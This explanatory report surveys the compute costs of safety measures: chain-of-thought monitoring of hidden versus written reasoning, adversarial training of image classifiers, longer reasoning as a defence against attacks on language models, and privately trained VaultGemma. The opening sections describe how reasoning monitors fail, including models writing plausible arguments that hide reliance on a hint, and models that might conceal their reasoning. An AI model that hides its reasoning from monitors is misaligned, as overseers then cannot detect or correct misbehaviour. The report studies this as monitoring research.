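On maths, hidden reasoning was about six points less accurate than written reasoning. On common-sense questions (ECQA), it was more accurate than written reasoning, but answering immediately was more accurate still. The models had learned to reason about the ECQA questions from short human explanations, which may have been little help in choosing an answer. Other studies that Ferreira and colleagues cite found that deleting the hidden states does not reduce accuracy on such questions, so these states may contain little reasoning to monitor.

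The researchers then added the correct answer to the prompt as a user's tentative guess. They counted a model as relying on this hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was present. Because the original models differed greatly in how often they followed hints, the researchers had first trained all of them to do so. This training hardly changed their accuracy without hints.

Some monitors read text, and another was a probe that used activations at the answer. The researchers measured each monitor's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case of hint reliance than to a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

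On maths problems, monitors that read written reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the answer of a hidden-reasoning model. The model's answer contradicted its last written step in 79% of cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other cases. On ECQA's common-sense questions, reading the written reasoning gave no advantage. Several lines of reasoning can support a common-sense answer, so the model could write a plausible argument for the hint. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning in the hint cases with unrelated reasoning, creating an obvious mismatch, the average AUROC of a text monitor rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

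On maths, a trained monitor did as well with hidden states translated into their closest words as it did with written reasoning, but on ECQA it did worse. The SIM-CoT decoder did not help on either task, so training a model to store readable steps did not make it easier to monitor. On ECQA, the decoder produced almost the same phrase about "people" for every hidden state.

The probe did best for most tasks and forms of reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to activations than on whether the reasoning was written or hidden. But the probe's performance fell more for hidden reasoning on unfamiliar questions, which a monitor in everyday use often has to handle. When the test questions changed from ECQA to another common-sense set, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 for written reasoning, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, which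 left the SIM-CoT probe at 0.53.

The experiment is too small to show that large models could switch to hidden reasoning without becoming harder to monitor. It covers short problems, one small base model and one behaviour, which the researchers induced by training. The probe also needed labelled examples, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. The experiment does not test whether any method for hidden states could do that.

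### Leading models in 2026

In OpenAI's 2025 results, neither of two large reinforcement learning runs made chains of thought much harder to monitor, but the company warned that much larger runs might. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site The Stack quotes the model card as finding a significant decrease "across most output token lengths". Astra's chains are therefore usually less informative than Sol's even at the same length, so shorter chains cannot explain the whole decline. Models might also conceal reasoning that they could have written down, in which case ordinary tests would overstate how easily they can be monitored.

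Astra's design could partly explain the decline. Forkast, another news site, reports that the model uses recurrent depth, which means it runs activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This adds hidden computation without adding text. OpenAI's overview does not mention the technique or give a cause for the decline.

Research on small models with this kind of design has had mixed results. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares models that repeat their layers four, six or eight times. When the monitor had access only to the chain of thought, more repetition reduced monitorability on logic, science and engineering questions in stress tests, but made little difference on five other tasks. When it had access only to the model's actions, the score on a legal task fell from 93% to 32% for a model with 1.4 billion weights,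 but rose slightly for one with 2.6 billion. Eight repetitions also take roughly twice the computation per token of four, so the design saves compute only if the model needs far fewer tokens.

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work for outside customers that involves tools, such as running code, at what the company calls a "significant compute cost". It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relied partly on chains of thought, some of the drop may reflect missed misbehaviour. Monitoring uses more compute as Astra is used more, and unless the monitors have improved, reading Astra's chains of thought detects less per unit of compute than reading Sol's would have.

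## Image classifiers trained to resist small input changes

An attacker can make an ordinary image classifier label a photograph of a horse as a ship by changing each pixel too slightly for anyone to notice. Developers can train a classifier to be much more robust to such changes, but this takes about nine times as much computation per training step, requires more training images and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

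Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel is stored as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. In the usual test, an attacker may change every number by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The ordinary classifier on the leaderboard correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered photographs and none of the attacked ones.

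Many small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and labels the image "ship" if the total is above zero. Changing one number by 8 moves the total by only 0.08, but changing every number by 8, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, can move the total by about 246.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem as

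$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the list of changes to its numbers, $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any one number, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the worst permitted change to each photograph. The outer minimum is the set of weights that does best on average against those worst changes.

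Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program searches step by step for a change that increases the loss. It starts with a small random change to the photograph. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss, moves the number by 2 in that direction, and limits its total change from the original value to 8. After ten steps, it updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph.

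Each inner step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With $K$ inner steps, each training iteration therefore takes $K+1$ pairs of passes instead of one, or about 11 times the compute of ordinary training when $K$ is 10.

Bartoldson and colleagues' more exact count is 9 times the computation of an ordinary update. A backward pass ordinarily takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary update takes as much as three forward passes. The inner steps skip the part of the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights, so each takes as much as two forward passes, or 20 for all ten. The rest of the update takes another 7, because this version of the loss also compares the classifier's outputs on the original and altered photographs. The total is 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary update.

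In the earlier formula, $a$ is about 8 if the number of updates stays the same, and $b$ is zero because the finished classifier runs as before. In practice, $b$ is often positive because the most robust classifiers are large.

Adversarial training makes harmful changes harder to find, but can't guarantee that none exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes two methods that offer guarantees. Randomized smoothing classifies each photograph several thousand times with different random noise and takes a vote, so $b$ is in the thousands. Lipschitz networks limit how far the output can move when the input changes. They don't need repeated classification, but their robust accuracy is still far below what researchers had hoped for.

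### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case simple enough for exact proofs. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to a point $\theta^*$ for one class or $-\theta^*$ for the other, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every number. They assumed that $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its entries are typically around 1 or −1, and that $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

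Under these assumptions, a single training example is very likely to be enough for an ordinary error rate of 1% or less. If an attacker may change each number by $\varepsilon$, the required number of examples $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The upper bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small but not negligible. Leaving the logarithm aside, inputs with 100 times as many numbers require about ten times as many examples. The lower bound applies to every possible learning algorithm, so better training methods can't get around it.

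To see why, take $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta^*$ equal to 1, and $\sigma = 5$. The classifier multiplies each number in a new input by the corresponding number in its one training example and adds up the results. If the input and the example both belong to the positive class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The total almost never falls below zero, so the classifier is almost always right.

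Suppose an attacker may change each number by 0.5. The numbers in the training example, which the classifier uses as weights, are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1. In ordinary use this noise largely cancels out, but an attacker can make all of it count in the same direction. The attacker can therefore lower the total by $10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 4.1$, or about 20,000, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. If the classifier instead uses the average of ten training examples, most of the noise cancels out and the average absolute value falls to about 1.5. The attacker can then lower the total by only 7,500, which leaves about 2,500 with a standard deviation of 900, and the error rate is below 1% again.

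Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning if every number in the original input is either +1 or −1, because rounding then removes small changes. This helps explain early success on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. An adversarially trained network reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network learned to resist attacks on virtually all its training photographs, but its robust accuracy on new ones was only 47%.

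### Whether robustness must reduce accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which more data would not solve the problem. Each input has many weak features and one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the class 95% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, each could average 0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the class more than 99% of the time.

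An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the weak features is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

In this example, no classifier can avoid a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point to the negative class. Without an attack, the input probably belongs to the negative class and its strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier must label it negative. But an attacker can make a positive input look exactly the same. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each input that a classifier gets right by using the weak features leaves it open to attack on 19 others. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most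 $19\delta$. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is right on 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an ordinary and a robust accuracy of 95%.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that real images from different classes differ by more than an attacker is usually allowed to change them. Any two CIFAR-10 training photographs from different classes differ by at least 54 in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. In all four image collections they measured, the smallest such difference was at least three times the usual permitted change, after they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

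If the classes are this far apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It could assign each photograph to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacked photograph is at most 8 from its original and at least 46 from anything in another class, so the attack never changes the classifier's answer.

The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would need to know every possible image in each class. The measurements cover only the images in these collections. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy, because robust classifiers do much worse on new images than on their training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap and improved both kinds of accuracy.

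Prach and Lampert show that a robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible to learn. Suppose each input has 20 strong features, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary table gives the correct class for each of the roughly one million combinations. A very faint extra feature always reveals the class. An ordinary learner can classify every input correctly using the faint feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust learner has to learn the table. A training set of 16,384 examples covers at most 1.6% of the table, so the robust learner does barely better than guessing on average. Each additional strong feature doubles the table.

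Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in photographs, which are more regular than an arbitrary table. Classifiers could reach high ordinary accuracy using only faint patterns that an attacker could easily erase, and more training data reliably improved robust performance. On this evidence, the loss of accuracy on photographs probably comes mostly from the difficulty of learning, and Tsipras and colleagues' example is a poor model of it. Extra data may still help ordinary classifiers more than robust ones at first, as Chen, Min and colleagues proved for two simple models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020).

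The accuracy loss remains large in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones on unaltered images. For robust classifiers matched with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The robust networks generally took more computation to train, and many used extra images, so the loss at equal compute is probably larger.

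Besides making networks more robust, adversarial training could make them easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels with the most influence on a robust network correspond better to what people see in the picture than those with the most influence on a standard network.

### Cheaper training and more data

Researchers have greatly reduced the computation needed for the inner search. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the changes to the photograph. *Fast is better than free* (2020) replaces the many inner steps with a single one, so by the $K+1$ rule it needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

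The savings came with some loss of accuracy. On RobustBench, an influential classifier from 2018 that used multi-step training has 87.14% ordinary accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The "free" method scores 86.11% and 41.47% with the same network design, and the "fast" method scores 83.34% and 43.21% with a smaller network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares methods on one small network. Robust accuracy was 46.95% with ten inner steps and 43.48% with a single-step method called ZeroGrad. Single-step training can also fail completely, when the network learns to resist the changes used in training but not those a longer search would find. In one of the paper's tests, which allowed much larger changes of up to 32, another single-step method scored 0% and ten-step training scored 4.13%.

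More data has brought much larger gains, and the extra images don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The first measures whether the classifier gives the right answer on the original image, which requires a label. The second measures only whether its answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, so developers can reduce it with unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect. More recently, developers have used image generators to make training images.

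These RobustBench entries show the improvement on CIFAR-10:

| Year | Extra training images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | Unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Both kinds of accuracy rose substantially, so making classifiers resistant to small input changes now sacrifices less accuracy. It takes more compute, however, because the classifiers learn from far more images and several of them are much larger. The 2024 classifier, which sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, took more than $10^{21}$ operations to train. By the rough estimate that Bartoldson and colleagues use, that is at least a fortieth of the compute used to train an early Llama language model with 6.7 billion weights.

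### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues built the 2024 classifier after studying how robustness depends on resources. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Making the network bigger shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither affects $E$.

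According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its number of training images. A network less than a third its size, trained longer with the same total compute, was about one percentage point more robust. The researchers also estimated that developers could halve the size of an optimal network and keep its performance by using about 10% more training compute. This is worthwhile for a classifier with many users, since it raises $a$ slightly but reduces the compute needed for every query.

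The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends the trend to about a billion times the compute of the largest training run. It also assumes training methods stay the same.

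To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy on the full test was 90.46%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would label all the other photographs correctly. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the 2,629 photographs no longer clearly showed the original object. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like an object from another class. Without those 727 photographs, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

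Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault in the test, although the exact share is uncertain because only three researchers judged the errors, and the network was their own. The result also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument. They showed that photographs from different classes are far apart, but their proof assumes that a photograph keeps its correct label whenever each of its numbers changes by no more than 8. For about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the attack apparently found a change within that limit that altered what people saw.

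The 2024 classifier still led RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the trained network with MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in its activations. The modified network at first scored 75.28%, and Bunzel still calls it the most robust because of that score. RobustBench later ran a stronger attack and lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same thing happened when the researchers applied MeanSparse to another classifier. MeanSparse seems to have made harmful input changes harder for the standard attacks to find without making the networks more robust.

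Another retrofit, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and has to run both for each photograph. Its accuracy is 95.19% on unaltered photographs, 1.5 percentage points higher than the leading classifier's, and 69.71% on attacked ones, 4 points lower.

### More reasoning as a defence for language models

Attackers can also mislead language models, by choosing words instead of pixel values. Developers can defend against this by filtering conversations for misuse or by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks they studied. With more reasoning, a variety of attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached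 zero, but there were important exceptions, including settings where extra reasoning did not help.

Unlike adversarial training, this defence adds nothing to training, so $a$ is zero. The additional reasoning instead uses more compute on every query, including harmless ones. If a model writes twice as many tokens as before, $b$ is about 1. Some of that compute may be worth using anyway, since longer reasoning often improves ordinary answers too.

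The benefit also depends on who can read the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Developers therefore have a reason to hide the chain of thought from users while letting their own monitors read it. Hiding it only partly solves the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and models that use tools remain vulnerable.

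*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation spent on reasoning at the time of use protects models most when they are already robust, including models that process images. Less robust models benefited only when the researchers weakened the attacks. A developer who skips adversarial training to save compute may therefore get less protection from each additional token of reasoning.

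## A language model trained with a privacy guarantee

Some attackers try to extract a model's training data rather than make it give a wrong answer. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, and these passages may contain someone's address or medical history. Developers filter personal details out of the text before training, but the filters miss some. For VaultGemma, a language model with about 1 billion weights, Google also changed the training algorithm to limit how much any single passage can influence the finished model. When Google released it in September 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained this way from the start. This training took a great deal of compute, and VaultGemma performs roughly as well as an ordinary model from 2019.

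### What differential privacy promises

Google's guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard condition:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Here $A$ is the randomized training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and $O$ is any set of models that training could produce. Ignoring $\delta$, including a record can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

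VaultGemma has an $\varepsilon$ of 2, which means that studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a certain passage was in the training data by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. An attacker who starts out thinking the chance is 50% can reach at most 88%, and one who starts at 1% can reach about 7%.

The $\delta$ allows a small chance of failure. A procedure that published each record outright with probability $\delta$ would still satisfy the inequality, so developers typically set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records, according to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025). VaultGemma's $\delta$ is about 1 in 9 billion, which is close to that limit for its 13 trillion tokens of text.

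The definition of a record matters as much as the two numbers. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones joined together. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can usually supply a fact that occurs in many. A phone number that appears on 100 web pages therefore has little protection.

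Repetition can also weaken the guarantee for a single document. *VaultGemma* (2025) states that the training mixture could include one document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate record, so applying the inequality once for each of seven copies allows a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing. Sinha and McKenna write that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers know which data belong to whom.

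### Adding noise to each training step

Google used differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which changes how each batch of examples updates the weights. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction and strength of the change an example calls for. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch. DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
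2. Clip it. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to that length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. Divide by the batch size $B$ and update the weights.

In a made-up model with two weights, a batch of four examples and a limit of 1, clipping has this effect:

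| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.57 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| C | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.51 | (0.5, −0.1) |
| D | (3.0, −4.0) | 5.00 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Sum | (4.5, −3.5) | | (2.1, −0.3) |

VaultGemma's $\sigma$ was about 0.6. If the noise happens to be (0.5, −0.7), the noisy sum is (2.6, −1.0) and the average is (0.65, −0.25). With a learning rate of 0.1, the program lowers the first weight by 0.065 and raises the second by 0.025.

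Without clipping, leaving out example D would change the sum by a length of 5, which would stand out against the noise. Clipping limits the change to at most 1, which is small enough that nobody can be sure whether D or the noise caused it. The program also chooses each batch at random, so an attacker doesn't know which steps might have used D. An accounting program adds up the possible leakage over all the steps to calculate $\varepsilon$.

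The noise in the sum does not depend on the batch size, so dividing by a larger $B$ leaves less noise in the average. In the batch of four, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.15. With VaultGemma's batches of about 518,000 sequences, it is roughly 0.0000012. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so for a billion weights it is about 0.04, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. With a batch of 1,000 and the same $\sigma$, the noise would have a length of about 19, far more than that of the average gradient.

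In ordinary training, developers can replace one large batch with many small ones with little loss, up to a point. That doesn't work with DP-SGD, because every step adds new noise. Each of Google's 2,048 chips processed 64 groups of four sequences before each update. After 100,000 updates, the model had processed about 53 trillion tokens, passing over much of the data several times. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

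Computing separate gradients also adds computation. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that training an image classifier privately took around four days, compared with eight hours for ordinary training with the same number of passes over the data. Google used shorter sequences than usual to save computation and make room for larger batches.

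### The best model size, batch and number of steps

Google chose these settings using scaling laws for private training. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in missing words, both without noise and at 18 levels of noise. They fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, which let them estimate the best settings for a given amount of compute, data and privacy.

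For the same compute, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. With $10^{22}$ operations, it should have about 100 million weights instead of about 10 billion. The remaining compute goes into larger batches and more training text. A standard rule for ordinary models is to use 20 training tokens per weight, but for private models with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, the best number is usually between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma was trained on about 53,000 tokens per weight. With a weaker guarantee, the best model is generally somewhat larger and trained with smaller batches and more steps.

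With 100 million records and $\varepsilon = 1$, more compute hardly improves the loss beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, when the best model has 114 million weights. Larger batches reduce the noise only up to a point, because they also use each record more often, which requires more noise for the same guarantee. The earlier formula for cost at equal capability fails here, since no amount of compute closes the gap without more data or a weaker guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could take records from a billion people, an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. Without privacy, a similar amount of compute could train a model of about 20 billion weights.

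Careful planning reduces the compute that private training needs. In one comparison, the recommended settings matched the best of three plausible alternatives with a fifth of the compute, and needed less than a hundredth of the compute required by settings suited to ordinary training. The scaling laws also held outside the original experiments, which used models that fill in gaps in text. Google applied a modified version of the method to VaultGemma, which predicts the next token, and predicted its final loss to within 1%.

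### How VaultGemma compares with ordinary models

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size and date, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
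| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by about 14 points on average. Some of the gaps are uncertain because NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model* page lists lower scores for Gemma 3, at 63.2 on BoolQ and 73.8 on PIQA. Besides privacy, the models differ in their training data, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 data. Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. This is slightly generous, because GPT-2 averages 3 points more than VaultGemma on the six tests with scores for both. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma does little better than guessing among four options.

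VaultGemma loses the most on general knowledge, as the guarantee would lead one to expect. It also sometimes makes unsupported claims instead of leaving out facts it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, but in a related experiment both found more errors in the privately trained model.

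Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data, over 15 passes. With $\varepsilon = 13$ or less, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. A model could learn more at the same $\varepsilon$ with a far larger dataset and batch, as VaultGemma evidently did. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more words, which may explain why the model makes up an answer.

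In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorising its training data. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when up to 10% of the text could differ, while every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did. Newer ordinary models memorise less than older ones, so VaultGemma's advantage on this test is shrinking, but its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

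Running VaultGemma takes no more compute than running another model of its size. But an equally capable ordinary model would probably be smaller, so the recurring cost $b$ is also positive at equal capability.

### Greater losses for small groups

Private training can conflict with another ethical constraint, that a system should work equally well for different groups of people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and did not change the number for the other digits. An ordinary classifier recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A privately trained classifier, with $\varepsilon$ about 6, recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

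In a dataset with 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for the darker-skinned faces. With private training, a classifier that judged whether tweets were positive or negative also lost more accuracy on African-American English than on standard American English.

DP-SGD's clipping and noise both reduced accuracy on the 8s, which fell to 93% with clipping alone and 77% with both. A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were long because the classifier had not yet learned to recognise them. When the classifier was trained without clipping or noise, the average gradient early in training had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for other digits. Clipping therefore removed most of what the classifier would have learned from the 8s. The clipped gradients of thousands of similar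 examples can add up to far more than the noise, but those of a few hundred may not. By the same reasoning, VaultGemma should lose the most accuracy on rare dialects and topics.

Researchers have since tried several ways to reduce the accuracy gap. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even larger gap on unbalanced digit data, where accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for the rare digit and 7 for the others. It proposes setting a separate clipping limit for each group. This requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they may not have that information or want to collect it.

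A later method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, avoids this by shrinking all gradients by the same factor. In the earlier four-gradient example, clipping changed the sum from (4.5, −3.5) to (2.1, −0.3), which almost erased example D's effect on the second weight. Dividing every gradient by 5 instead gives a sum of (0.9, −0.7). This keeps the original direction, but the sum is shorter, so the same noise distorts it more. Demelius and colleagues found that the method may not work reliably because its results depend on training settings such as the learning rate.

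They also tested a more optimistic claim, that the gap mostly disappears when developers choose training settings specifically for private models. These settings often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the gap. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information, which uses up part of the privacy guarantee.

Balanced data would not completely solve the problem either. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal losses to clipping and differences in the strength of each group's features, as well as to group size. Citing earlier research, Demelius and colleagues note that very strict privacy can make groups more equal, but only because the model's answers become more random for everyone.

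Groups can also differ in how much privacy they get. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) presents a version of DP-SGD that evens out privacy risk across groups. On two image datasets, private training reduced accuracy by about 2%, and the fairer version reduced it by about another 2%.

### Adding privacy to a finished model

The owner of an ordinary language model can protect personal data in several ways without retraining the model from scratch, but none of them gives the privacy guarantee that VaultGemma has.

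| Method | Data protected | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data only | $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | A short private training run |
| Unlearning | Data chosen for removal | None for most methods | Short extra training and tests |
| Ordinary retraining without the data | Data chosen for removal | Complete, if every copy is gone | A full training run each time |
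| Private retraining | Every training sequence | $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | A larger training run and lost capability |

In private fine-tuning, the developer uses DP-SGD only when training a finished model further, for example on a hospital's records. The original model may have memorised personal details, and fine-tuning does not reliably erase them. The VaultGemma technical report warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download its weights.

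The method is practical for larger models, though. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, the company has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way. It also does less damage to a model's knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On science topics, 56.1% of its claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$. Private fine-tuning largely preserved what the model had learned in pretraining but taught it little that was new. On recent AI topics, the private version scored 31.6%, no better than the original model's 32.9%.

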